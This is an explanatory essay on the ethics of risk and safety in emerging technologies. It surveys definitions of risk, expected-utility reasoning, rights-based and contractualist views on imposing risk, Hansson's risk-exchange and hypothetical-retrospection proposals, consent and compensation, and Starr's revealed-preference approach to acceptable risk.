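# The ethics of risk and safety in emerging technologies

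## What risk, uncertainty and safety mean

The ethics of risk concerns when it is permissible to expose others to a chance of harm. Companies do this when they run chemical plants, governments when they license reactors, and laboratories when they release powerful AI systems. The people exposed often have no say. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, traces the scientific study of risk to public concern about new technologies in the late 1960s, when managers and regulators began to want exact knowledge of dangers. Moral philosophers took up the subject later. Engineers, economists, regulators and philosophers now use the same terms, but not always with the same meanings.

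### The senses of "risk"

In everyday speech, "risk" loosely means any situation in which something bad might happen. Specialists use the word more narrowly, in at least five ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, shows the differences by applying all five to smoking.

| What "risk" denotes | Example |
|---|---|
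| An unwanted event that may or may not occur | Lung cancer is a major risk for smokers. |
| The cause of such an event | Smoking is the biggest health risk in industrialized countries. |
| The probability of such an event | A smoker's risk of losing years of life to a smoking-related disease is about 50%. |
| The expected harm: probability multiplied by severity | Smoking carries a higher total risk than any other cause that analysts have studied. |
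| The fact that the chooser knows the probabilities | Choosing whether to smoke is a "decision under risk", because the odds of the various diseases are well known. |

People easily slide from one meaning of "risk" to another. If a smoker has a 10% chance of getting lung cancer, "the risk" might refer to the cancer, the smoking or the 10%. Professions also use the word differently. A bridge engineer who states the risk of collapse means a probability, while an analyst comparing nuclear power with fossil fuels usually means the expected harm from each. In finance, risk often means how widely returns vary around their average, whether above or below it.

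Attempts to impose a single definition of risk have failed. Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018), in *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, consider one definition unrealistic and list seven verbal definitions instead. They treat every numerical measure as a description of risk, not as risk itself. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, calls the demand for a single meaning, usually expected harm, "linguistic imperialism". He worries that someone who defines risk as expected harm may come to assume that this number is also enough to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

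### Hazard and expected harm

A hazard is something that can cause harm, whether or not the harm is likely. OPSS, the United Kingdom's product-safety regulator, defines risk as a function of the level of the hazard and the likelihood that it will cause harm. A drum of poison is the same hazard in a locked store as in a playground, but the risk is much lower in the store. Aven and colleagues give one way to calculate risk, which is to multiply the probability that the hazardous event occurs by the probability that somebody is exposed when it does, and by the average damage in that case. Locking the store reduces the risk by making exposure less likely.

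To find the expected harm of an activity, an analyst multiplies the severity of each possible harm by its probability and adds up the results. Hansson gives the example of 200 deep-sea divers who each face a 0.1% chance of death in an operation. The expected number of deaths is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2, which means that over a long series of such operations, an average of one diver would die for every five operations.

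Analysts can add the expected harms of very different accidents into one total for a whole plant or industry. In a 1985 article that Hansson quotes, B. L. Cohen estimated that the worst reactor meltdown normally considered would kill 50,000 people, but put its probability at one in 100 million per reactor-year. On those figures, such a meltdown accounted for only about two per cent of the average health effects of reactor accidents. The use of "risk" to mean expected harm entered the field with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American study of nuclear accidents, and is now standard technical usage in many disciplines.

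The expected number of deaths does not show how likely a disaster is or how many people it could kill. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1 in 10 chance of 10 deaths both come to one expected death, yet many people would put more effort into preventing the larger disaster. Aven and colleagues consider expected values informative for large populations and for individual risk, "but not otherwise".

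### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists sort choices by how much the chooser knows. Hansson contrasts a roulette table with an unexplored jungle. Given a fair wheel, the gambler can calculate the probability of every outcome, and so decides under risk. The explorer knows that the jungle holds tigers and poisonous snakes but can only guess at the chance of an attack. This is uncertainty: the explorer knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. The jungle probably also holds dangerous species that nobody has yet described. With respect to these the explorer is in ignorance, since even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. (Usage varies. Some decision theorists keep "ignorance" for cases with no information at all about probabilities, and some count unknown outcomes as part of "uncertainty".)

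Strictly speaking, hardly any real decision involves fully known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the only clear cases are textbook examples, which stipulate that the coin or die is fair. In all other cases, the probability is an estimate. Some estimates are very good, such as a machine part's failure rate, which an engineer can safely treat as known after long experience with the part. For a new type of part, the figure may be only an expert's opinion, though it looks the same in a report.

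Treating a problem as a decision under risk is therefore a choice to simplify it. This is often reasonable, because nobody can keep every doubt open at once. An engineer working on one part of a machine has to take the rest for granted for now. For Hansson, it matters that people can abandon the simplification when the stakes rise. For example, someone who has checked a revolver and found it empty may say they know it is unloaded, but they can still sensibly refuse if another person points it at their head and asks to pull the trigger.

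Hansson says that analysts who forget they have simplified suffer from "tuxedo syndrome", because they have dressed for the casino but are walking into the jungle. He imagines experts who report a 1 in 100 million chance that a new therapeutic microbe will mutate and become virulent. The main question for officials may be how far to trust the report. If they think there is even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake in the analysis, that is ten thousand times the reported chance of the microbe becoming virulent. Such a mistake would mean that nobody had shown the microbe to be safe, though it would not mean that the microbe was dangerous.

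Bayesians, who hold that a rational person gives every statement a probability as a degree of belief, would reject much of this classification. They think one can always assign a probability to the tiger. Hansson replies that human minds are too limited to maintain such a system of beliefs. A more practical difficulty is that a probability based on thousands of trials can be identical to one based on a hunch. One of the formats that Aven and colleagues list addresses this by presenting each probability with the knowledge behind it and a judgement of how strong that knowledge is. The format helps less with ignorance, because people can't assign a probability to a particular outcome that nobody has thought of.

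### Expected utility

Expected harm counts only losses. Decision theory has a more general measure that takes in benefits as well. Give each possible outcome x a probability p(x) and a utility u(x), which is a number for how good or bad the outcome would be. The expected utility of an option with three possible outcomes is then

p(x₁) · u(x₁) + p(x₂) · u(x₂) + p(x₃) · u(x₃)

and the standard rule is to choose the option with the highest total. A lottery ticket with a 50% chance of a prize worth 10 units of utility, and a 50% chance of nothing, has an expected utility of 5.

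The usual argument for the rule is based on long-run averages. In an example of Hansson's, a region can expect 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, chance largely evens out, so making seat belts compulsory will almost certainly save about 100 lives a year. Between a 0.001 chance of killing 50 people and a 0.1 chance of killing one, the rule favours the first, with 0.05 expected deaths against 0.1, but somebody who faces this choice only once cannot know which option will lead to fewer deaths. Applying the rule across many decisions restores some of the averaging. However, no set of decisions is large enough to average out a nuclear war, so the argument is weakest for the largest catastrophes.

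### Risk assessment and risk management

Governments cannot decide what to do from these calculations alone, so regulators usually separate risk assessment from risk management. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which a committee wrote after bitter American disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, is the classic statement of this division. Risk assessment uses the available facts to estimate a hazard's effects on health. Risk management involves weighing the possible policies and choosing one, considering engineering, cost and politics as well as the assessment.

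For a chemical, the assessment has up to four steps. Assessors first ask whether the substance causes a disease (hazard identification). They then work out how the probability of disease changes with the amount of exposure (dose-response assessment) and how much exposure people actually have (exposure assessment). Finally, they combine these findings to describe the risk and its uncertainties (risk characterization). An agency might learn from a complete assessment how many cancers a solvent is likely to cause, but deciding whether to ban the solvent, restrict it or leave it alone is part of risk management.

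The committee did not think the boundary was perfectly clean, since assessors have to make some policy choices of their own where data are missing. It thought that the two activities should remain distinct but that the people doing them needed to talk to each other, and it did not want a separate organization to do the assessing.

### Two senses of "safe"

"Safe" can mean that no harm will occur or that the risk is acceptably low. Regulators nearly always intend the second meaning, under which a safe airliner can still crash. Aven and colleagues define "safe" as "without unacceptable risk", and Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, cites an international aviation standard that likewise defines safety as reducing and controlling risks to an acceptable level.

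The two meanings also differ when a risky activity happens to cause no harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bridge with a 50% chance of collapsing under one very heavy transport. The owners decide against reinforcing it, and the load gets across without damage. No harm occurred, but few people would call the crossing safe. The regulators' meaning depends on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable and by what standard, so two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether something is safe.

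Möller (2005), in *Analysing Safety*, argues that safety depends on how much we know as well as on the level of risk, and so is not just the opposite of risk. Two designs may have the same estimated chance of failure, but if one estimate rests on decades of records and the other on little more than guesswork, it would be odd to call the designs equally safe. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, makes a similar point with an imaginary ship. Calculations show that it is almost unsinkable, and that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. He thinks a good engineer would install the lifeboats anyway, because the calculations may be wrong. The builders of the Titanic trusted its watertight compartments and provided lifeboats for only about half of those on board.

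### What makes a technology "emerging"

Gaps in knowledge are usually widest when a technology is new. *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (Rotolo, Hicks and Martin, 2015) drew five attributes from twelve earlier studies that defined the term. An emerging technology is radically novel and grows relatively fast. It has some coherence, meaning that a community has formed around it and it has an identity apart from the technologies it came from. It could have a prominent impact on at least one area of life, but most of that impact lies in the future and so is uncertain and ambiguous. Definitions still vary by field, though *Detecting Emerging Technologies in Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem Using an Indicator-based Model* (2022) drew on the same five attributes.

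Whether a technology counts as new here depends on what it is used for. Wireless communication began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves. It became radically new again when people used it to transmit voices, and again when they used it for data.

The last attribute explains why emerging technologies seldom allow decisions under risk. Rotolo and colleagues use "uncertainty" to mean the difficulty of assigning probabilities to possible outcomes. They use "ambiguity" to mean that a technology's uses are still changing and different groups want different things from it, so the possible outcomes are not fully known. This is ignorance in the sense of the unexplored jungle. They treat uncertainty and ambiguity as matters of degree, and expect both to shrink as a technology matures, until probabilities can perhaps replace guesses.

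One thing a new technology lacks is a record of accidents. Investigators can use crash statistics to learn how often an airbag fails to inflate, but a substantially new design has no crashes to study. Even long use may not provide enough data. Hansson observed that severe reactor accidents had been too few for anyone to estimate their probability from experience. Some things about a new technology are known, however. Smartphones were largely a combination of existing technologies, and the failure rate of a familiar component may carry over to a new product. Existing records tend not to show how the whole product will behave or what people will do with it.

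### Questions the numbers leave open

Better data would narrow these gaps, but even a perfect estimate of expected harm would cover only how likely and how severe the harms are. Hansson describes a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the population outweigh the total damage to health. The people who live nearby suffer all the damage and receive a much smaller share of the benefits. Adding up the harms and benefits gives the same total no matter who receives them, so who bears the risk and who gains from it have to be considered separately.

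It also matters who chose the risk. Hansson writes that risks are "taken, run, or imposed". Risking one's own life to make a fortune is morally different from risking a stranger's, even if the probability of death is the same. Acts and policies that expose other people to a chance of harm are risk impositions. Hansson argues that justifying them requires reasons for exposing a particular person, "Ms Smith", to the risk. Showing that a risk of that size is acceptable in general is not enough.

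Hansson wants experts to investigate the facts and options, but leaves decisions about risk to the wider political process, which can consider values that no calculation includes. Experts sometimes complain that public fears bear little relation to their estimates. The complaint may at times be fair, but in other cases the experts are talking about the size of the risk, while the public is worried about how reliable the estimates are or objects to anyone gambling with a possible calamity.

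## When it is permissible to expose others to risk

It is seriously wrong to throw a brick from a high building at a person below. It is also wrong, but in a different way, to throw the brick without checking whether anyone is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these two acts to show that calculating probabilities leaves out part of what matters. The first thrower may well miss and the second may well hit somebody, so explaining the difference between the two wrongs requires considering what each thrower intended and how much care they took.

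Someone who carelessly throws a brick does wrong by taking the chance of hitting a person, even if the brick lands on an empty pavement and nothing in the outcome is bad. Ethics therefore has to assess risk-taking itself as well as outcomes. Moral philosophers long left such problems to decision theorists. The usual assumption was that ethics only had to settle the value of definite outcomes, such as a death or a broken promise, and that decision theory could then combine those values with probabilities.

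In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of injury can be and still violate someone's rights, if injuring them would. Writers on risk are still trying to answer this question. If any chance at all is enough, nobody may drive a car, but if only a large chance is enough, somebody has to justify where to draw the line between large and small.

### Counting expected deaths

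Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total good they do, can avoid Nozick's question because they do not start from rights. When outcomes are uncertain, most of them maximize expected utility. If every death counts equally, this means choosing the option with the fewest expected deaths.

Suppose a planner must choose between a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person will die and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people will die. The expected deaths are

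1/1,000 × 1 = 0.001

1/100,000 × 50 = 0.0005

The rule favours the option that risks a disaster, because it has half the expected deaths of the alternative. Many people would give extra weight to avoiding large disasters, but the rule forbids this.

It also forbids a common idea of fairness. Suppose the planner can either expose one person to a 0.9 chance of death or expose each of a hundred people to a 0.01 chance. The expected deaths are

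0.9 × 1 = 0.9

0.01 × 100 = 1.0

The planner must therefore put nearly all the danger on one person. The calculation gives this result even though spreading the risk would seem fairer to many people and, if the hundred risks are independent, would give a 37% chance that nobody will die, compared with 10% if one person bears the whole risk.

Utilitarians can reply that the problem lies in the expected-utility rule, which they are free to give up. Some judge an act only by what actually happens, though they then have to say that the careless brick-thrower did nothing wrong if the pavement was empty. Others could keep the rule but stop treating deaths as additive, since losing fifty people at once may also destroy a village. Or they can stand by the original verdicts and appeal to long-run averages. Over ten choices of the second kind, spreading the risk would kill about ten people and concentrating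 it about nine, but that difference is a weak reason to give the one person facing a 90% chance of death.

### Rights and duties

The strictest answer a rights theorist could give Nozick is that people have a right that others do nothing to increase their chance of being harmed. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, tests this with the example of making toast. A toaster can start a fire that kills a neighbour. The chance may be one in billions, but it is not zero, so a strict right against risk, or a strict duty never to raise anyone's risk, would forbid making toast, driving and most other things that people do near each other.

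Nozick thought that rights theorists had no basis for the obvious solution, which is to protect people only against risks above some threshold, though regulators do set numerical limits. In their tradition, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. If a harm that is certain can be that small and still count, it is hard to see why an uncertain harm should have to reach a minimum probability.

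Smith gives two cases in which a cut-off for permissible risk leads to the wrong answer. In one, the limit is 1 in 500,000. A man picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet, then spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. Each gun has six chambers, so the chance of a shot is 1 in 600,000, which is within the limit. Yet a bystander could rightly use force to stop him, and the man could not justify his act by saying that he enjoyed it.

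In the other case, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. He can dump it in a pond that he shares with one neighbour, who would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of harmful exposure. Or he can dump it in a river, where a million people downstream would each have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. If the limit lies between these two risks, only dumping in the pond infringes anyone's rights. But if the risks are independent, dumping in the river has a more than 60% chance of harming at least one person. A polluter could satisfy any such limit by spreading the risk over enough people.

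McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, returns to the strict right but denies that infringing a right is always wrong. For example, a person who suddenly falls ill may take a little of a life-saving drug from an absent neighbour's supply, but owes compensation afterwards because taking it infringes the neighbour's property rights. McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by its expected harm and argues that the heavier the burden, the more good an act must do to justify it. Ordinary driving needs little justification, while speeding needs a strong one, such as having a critically injured passenger. In normal circumstances, no amount of good would justify exposing somebody to high levels of radiation.

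This gives a better answer about the chemical, since dumping it in the river would infringe the rights of a million people. The revolver case is harder to explain. McCarthy imagines a Sunday drive that gives Jones, who lives near the road, a one in a million chance of dying, and a game of Russian roulette that gives Jones the same chance of dying and the player as much pleasure as the driver gets. The burdens and benefits are the same, yet only the drive seems permissible. McCarthy suggests that intentions may explain the difference, because the player means to put Jones at risk and the driver does not. Smith replies with the case of a man who plays roulette on his neighbour only because someone has promised him a slice of toast for it. The man has no wish to endanger anybody, but he acts hardly any better than if he did.

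Smith also objects that McCarthy makes rights too easy to override. If making toast infringes the neighbours' rights, and wanting toast is enough to justify the infringement, then a right gives very little protection. Smith thinks we should reconsider what risk is, and ask how abnormal, as well as how improbable, it would be for an act to cause harm.

There is also some doubt about whether a risk that never results in harm can infringe a right. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) discusses an argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry, who imagines a toxin in workplace air that makes about 25% of exposed men ill. If scientists understood the toxin fully, they could say which men would fall ill. The 25% figure describes the group and adds nothing to the fact that a particular man is or is not susceptible. Perry concludes that risks are not harms in themselves. He still thinks that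 imposing them can infringe rights, because people have an interest in the security of their lives and health as well as in avoiding injury.

Steigleder proposes that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others without sufficient reason, but also a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. A risk is permissible if it is so bound up with ordinary action that a general ban would take away too much freedom. A risk needs a specific justification if letting everyone impose it would do too much damage to people's well-being. This avoids setting an arbitrary numerical threshold. However, someone still has to decide how much freedom or well-being is too much to lose, which is largely the question Nozick asked.

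### Contractualism and the vaccine cases

Contractualists try to protect individuals without treating every risk as an infringement. The best-known version of contractualism comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of what it does to them personally, and different people's objections cannot be added together. Nobody can reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else much more heavily. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that a contractualist would therefore save one person from a terminal illness rather than spare any number of people a mild headache.

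It is less clear how strong a person's objection to a risk is. Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects before anyone acts, so a person with a 1% chance of dying has only a weak objection. Ex post contractualists look at the harms they expect to result. If they expect somebody to die, that person's objection has the full weight of a death, even though nobody yet knows who it will be.

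The philosopher Johann Frick compares the two approaches with an imaginary virus that will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. There is time to produce only one type. (The names below are only for convenience.)

| Vaccine | What happens to the children |
|---|---|
| Disabling | Every child survives, but each has one leg permanently paralysed. |
| Chancy | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. About 1,000 children will die. |
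| Selective | 999,000 children survive unharmed. The other 1,000, already identified by their genes, are certain to die. |

Ex post contractualists would choose the disabling vaccine over the other two, because death is a greater burden than a paralysed leg. They would probably be indifferent between the chancy vaccine and the selective one. Frick finds this implausible and defends the ex ante view, which ranks the chancy vaccine first, the disabling one second and the selective one last. A 0.1% chance of death is a smaller burden than the certainty of a paralysed leg, while the 1,000 identified children can object to the selective vaccine because it would mean certain death for them.

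Frick's main argument begins with a single child. Rüger sets it out with numbers, giving full health a value of 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. For a child called Ann, the expected values are

disabling vaccine: 1 × 8 = 8

chancy vaccine: 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99

Anyone who cared only about Ann would give her the chancy vaccine. The same is true of every other child, so whoever chooses this vaccine can tell each child that the choice was in that child's interest. If Ann were the only patient and died, she would have no complaint about the choice. Frick asks why she should have one just because other children received the same vaccine.

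The ex post view also seems to forbid many ordinary activities. Aircraft parts will eventually fall on somebody, and a serious injury is worse than going without flights. If different people's objections cannot be added together, that one injury is enough to rule out air travel, and similar reasoning would rule out many bridges.

### Objections to judging by prospects

The ex ante view faces a problem when people know that someone will suffer but do not know who. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, takes an example from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to set it off. Only one person nearby can operate the device that can remove it, and she will catch pneumonia if she goes out. The explosion would do ten times as much harm as the pneumonia. Each labourer has only a 1% chance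 of injury, so his objection to her staying in bed has a strength of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, while her objection to going out has a strength of 1. On the ex ante view, she may therefore stay in bed. Reibetanz Moreau argues that the injured labourer's objection should count in full, because it makes no moral difference that nobody knows in advance who he will be.

Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view for another reason. Suppose a society picks a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments, whether they agree or not. If the research benefits everyone and the chance of selection is tiny, the scheme may improve everyone's prospects, in which case the ex ante view would permit it. Frick answers that the people in charge must be able to justify each stage of a policy to everyone at the time. The scheme fails this test because they cannot justify the experiment to an unwilling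 subject once they know who it is.

Rüger describes a case that this test does not seem to catch. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. He will either shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the hostage inside, or shoot at the 25 boxes of extra-heavy glass, whose splinters will disfigure the hostages and reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. You have to choose, or he will kill them all. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism tells you to save her, because her death is a far greater burden than a disfigurement. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in which. Each hostage's expected well-being is then

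if he shoots at the weak box: (25/26) × 10 + (1/26) × 0 ≈ 9.62

if he shoots at the others: (1/26) × 10 + (25/26) × 9.5 ≈ 9.52

On the ex ante view, you should now let the hostage in the weak box die, though painting the boxes seems a poor reason to do so. A utilitarian would reach the same conclusion, since 25 losses of 0.5 total 12.5, which is more than the loss of 10 from one death. Rüger argues that Frick has gone back to adding up different people's burdens, which contractualists set out to avoid.

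*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends a third option, which discounts an objection only when the risk is objective. A risk that exists merely because people lack information does not reduce the objection. The hostage in the opaque box would presumably keep a full objection, since nothing about the glass is a matter of objective chance. But many everyday risks may also exist only because people lack information. Rüger doubts that there are any objective chances in the physical world. If there are none, a contractualist who accepts this option would discount nothing, as on the ex post view.

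### Suikkanen's combined view

Suikkanen keeps the ex post view but allows people to object to the risks they have lived under as well as to the harms they suffer. If a man plays Russian roulette on somebody, the victim can complain about the danger even if the gun does not fire, and has a second complaint if it does. Suikkanen adds up each person's complaints but never combines the complaints of different people.

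In the vaccine case, a child who receives the disabling vaccine can object both to the paralysis and to having faced a 100% risk of it. A child who dies after the chancy vaccine can object to the death and to having faced a 0.1% risk of it. Suikkanen argues that the difference in risk can outweigh the difference in harm. The chancy vaccine is then the better choice, as it is on the ex ante view.

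Suikkanen gives no figures, but Rüger's numbers show how much weight the risks would need. A paralysed leg costs 2 units of well-being and death costs 10. Suppose that the seriousness of a risk is its expected harm, and let w be the weight that risks have compared with harms. The objections are then

to the disabling vaccine: 2 + w × 2

to the chancy vaccine: 10 + w × 0.01

The objection to the disabling vaccine is stronger only if w is more than about 4, which means that having faced certain paralysis counts for more than about four times as much as the paralysis itself. This is strange, because a 100% risk of harm hardly seems to be a burden separate from the harm itself.

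Suikkanen also applies the view to another of Frick's cases. A miner called Gareth is trapped underground, and there is enough money to rescue him or to improve safety in the mine, but not both. The improvements would cut the risk of death for each of 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, saving about two lives. The ex ante view favours Gareth, who is almost certain to die without help. It still favours him if there are a million other miners and the improvements would save about 20,000 lives, because each miner's risk is the same as in the first version. Frick accepts that other moral considerations, such as the well-being of so many people, must then override what is owed to Gareth.

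Suikkanen tries to explain both cases within contractualism. Gareth can object both to his death and to being unable to rely on others for help, which is enough to favour him when there are 100 other miners. With a million, a principle of always rescuing the trapped person would expose everyone to serious risks throughout their lives, and the miners who die can object to that too. This explanation depends on such choices arising often, because in the case itself each miner's extra risk is two percentage points however many miners there are.

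Suikkanen points out that some version of the combined view will match whatever people think about when to favour the larger group, depending on how heavily it weighs risks. This protects the view from counterexamples, but someone who is unsure what to do must choose how heavily to weigh risks before the view can help. Rüger's later survey of the debate still presents the ex ante and ex post views as the two main approaches.

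### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

Hansson takes the everyday practice of accepting risks from one another as his starting point. His argument runs as follows.

1. People may not normally harm one person to benefit another. If I damage your property against your wishes, I cannot excuse it by pointing out that somebody else gained more than you lost.
2. The same should apply to risk. Everyone has a right that others not expose them to a risk of harm to their health or property.
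3. This right is defeasible, meaning that strong enough reasons can override it. Otherwise social life would be impossible, since drivers endanger pedestrians and chimney smoke can damage the neighbours' lungs.
4. The small size of a risk, or its benefit to society as a whole, is not a good enough reason. Both ignore the particular person who bears it.
5. A mutual exchange can be a good enough reason. You may drive near me because I may drive near you, and both of us are better off than if neither could.
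6. The exchange can also involve different risks. A person who never travels by car may have to accept other people's traffic in return for using a wood stove that pollutes more than theirs.

Hansson concludes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The system may have to include help for people who are worse off because of illness or disability.

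Hansson prefers this to a simpler test from negligence law, which asks whether an average person would take the same risk if they bore all its costs and received all its benefits. He thinks that test would allow too much risk, because some people are more cautious than average and a society that respects autonomy should not override their wishes merely because most people feel differently.

But Hansson's own view has a similar problem. A very cautious person might gladly give up driving if everyone else did too, yet the exchange of risks exposes her to traffic anyway. He can say that she benefits from the system as a whole, but by her own standards she may not.

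The more risks and benefits an exchange covers, the harder it is to tell whether it is fair. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) imagines Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path, never flies and loses an arm to falling debris. If the system is air travel alone, Jeb gains nothing and the flights are wrong. If it includes all the risks and benefits of modern society, he may well gain more than he loses, but then so would many people who live beside a badly run chemical plant. The condition that the system must be fair could rule out the plant, but only once someone has defined a fair share of risk. Exchange also does little for people who cannot expose anyone to risk in return, such as future generations who inherit a waste dump.

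### Looking back from a possible future

Hansson has also proposed a way of making particular decisions, which he calls hypothetical retrospection. The decision-maker imagines looking back on the decision from several possible futures and asks in each one whether it was morally acceptable. Hansson was struck by how rarely a company defends a serious accident by arguing that the policy behind it was good on average. Once people have died, those responsible usually say that they should have done more or that somebody else was to blame. Hansson thinks that if nobody would use this expected-utility argument after the accident, it was a poor basis for the decision beforehand.

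The decision-maker lists the options and, for each one, looks for the future in which it would be hardest to defend. For each future, they ask what they should have done given what they knew at the time, judged by the values they hold now. If one option is acceptable in every future, they should choose it. If none is, they should choose the one whose worst failure is least unacceptable.

This is different from trying to avoid regret. An investor who turns down a risky company may regret it when the shares soar and still think the decision was right. In Hansson's example, a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building. If there is never a fire, the owner can still defend the purchase, because the alarm might have saved lives. If there is a fire, the owner may regret not installing sprinklers, which cost much more, but can point out that a fire was unlikely and that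 the money was needed elsewhere. Probabilities therefore still matter, but they are only one kind of argument.

The careless brick-thrower fails the test. If the brick hit somebody, the thrower would have no defence, because looking down first would have taken only a few seconds.

One objection is that the imaginary journey adds nothing, because a decision-maker who uses only present knowledge and values could compare the options directly. Hansson replies that imagining an accident in detail makes people take it more seriously and notice who is exposing whom to danger. This is a psychological claim, and he had no data from actual use of the method to support it.

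The method can also make people too cautious. A decision that led to a vivid disaster is hard to defend, even if the disaster was very unlikely and nearly everything possible had been done to prevent it. Hansson admits that making a decision fully acceptable after such a disaster may require precautions so expensive that they would be unacceptable in the likelier futures where nothing goes wrong. He falls back on choosing the option with the least bad worst case, but the method provides no way to compare how unacceptable different failures are. A utilitarian and a rights theorist could both follow it carefully and reach different decisions. Hansson presents it as a framework for moral argument and does not claim it is a complete theory.

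### Why a patient's consent is not a good model

In medicine, the question these theories try to answer is largely settled by consent. A surgeon explains the risks of an operation, and the patient agrees or refuses. A patient's refusal can be final because the patient bears most of the consequences and the hospital can still operate on others.

Most technological risks cannot be limited to people who consent to them. An airline cannot fly over a town and expose only the residents who have agreed to it. If everyone exposed to a risk could refuse it, as a patient can refuse treatment, one person could ground every flight or keep all cars off the roads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as "a society of stalemates". In practice, a company also often cannot find everyone its activities might harm, let alone inform them.

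Some philosophers replace actual consent with what people would agree to under fair conditions. John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what position they would have in it, or even the probabilities. He thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi, who had used a similar idea earlier, let them assume an equal chance of being anyone. If a fifth of the population were migrant workers, for example, each person would assume a 20% chance of becoming one. They would then choose the society with the highest expected utility. These different assumptions about what the choosers know lead to opposite attitudes to risk. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that either version of hypothetical consent helps much with real dangers, where people generally know who they are and where they live.

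A more practical substitute is collective consent, in which people have a say in the decision but no individual veto. An elected parliament might approve a reactor, or residents might vote on a factory. This avoids the stalemate, but a majority can vote to put the danger on a minority, such as the neighbours of Hansson's polluting factory. Hansson's condition that a risk must work to the advantage of the person exposed could limit what majorities may do. A national vote also excludes people abroad, which is a problem for risks that cross borders, including any from the development of advanced AI.

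### Paying for risks and paying for harms

Compensation could make a risk easier to justify to people like Jeb, who gain nothing from it. Endörfer supposes that ten million people live under flight paths without ever flying, and that each has a one in a million chance of serious injury, so about ten will be hurt. The airlines could pay each injured person $500,000, which Endörfer assumes is enough to make up for the harm. Or they could pay everyone $0.50 in advance and nothing more. The expected cost is $5 million either way.

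The two schemes are worth the same to a risk-neutral person who considers only prospects, and raising the advance payment from fifty cents to $1 would make it the better deal. Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualists therefore cannot explain why Jeb should receive anything more after he has lost his arm, though it would be callous to tell him only that he has already received fifty cents.

Defenders of the ex ante view could say that everyone has a separate duty to help an injured person. Endörfer replies that if this duty covers only emergency care, it leaves Jeb far worse off than he needs to be. If it requires full compensation for the injury, nobody is left with a burden serious enough to rule out air travel, so an ex post contractualist can allow it too, which removes the main objection to the ex post view. Defenders could also reply that people are risk-averse and would prefer the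 protection of a large payment if they were hurt. Endörfer thinks that a somewhat larger payment in advance would be enough to change their minds.

The case for paying the injured is strong, but it is strongest for harms that money can repair. Nozick defines full compensation as leaving a person no worse off than if the harmful act had never taken place, which no payment can do for someone who has died. Money can still support the victim's family and give companies a reason to be careful. But while it might make the risk of a damaged roof or a broken leg acceptable to the person who bears it, it cannot do the same for a risk of death.

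## How safe is safe enough

Regulators who license reactors or cars need a standard for acceptable risk, even though philosophers have not agreed on when people may put one another at risk. They can infer acceptable risk from past behaviour or ask the public directly. They can also compare the cost of safety with the deaths it prevents, set fixed limits, or require a new technology to be no more dangerous than the old one. A technology can meet one of these standards and fail another.

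### Inferring acceptance from behaviour

The American engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), looked for an answer in accident statistics. He thought society had arrived by trial and error at acceptable balances between the benefits of technologies and the deaths they cause. If so, an analyst can use the risks people run and the benefits they gain to work out how much risk they accept, a method called revealed preferences.

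Starr plotted the risk of death in various activities against an estimate of their benefit in dollars. He classed some activities, such as hunting and skiing, as voluntary and others, such as the use of electric power, as involuntary. People seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk also seemed to grow roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous. Starr suggested that people might use the risk of dying from disease as a yardstick for other risks.

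Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's data and got different results. Part of Starr's evidence that acceptable risk rises with the third power of benefit was that miners' accident rates rose steeply with their wages. But miners would earn something even if the work were safe. After subtracting $2 an hour for this, Otway and Cohen found a roughly linear relationship. For the voluntary activities, the best-fitting exponent was 1.8. For the involuntary ones it was about 6, but that curve had only three usable points, because Starr had placed the fourth, natural hazards, arbitrarily. The two curves also cross, so the data do not support any single ratio between voluntary and involuntary risks.

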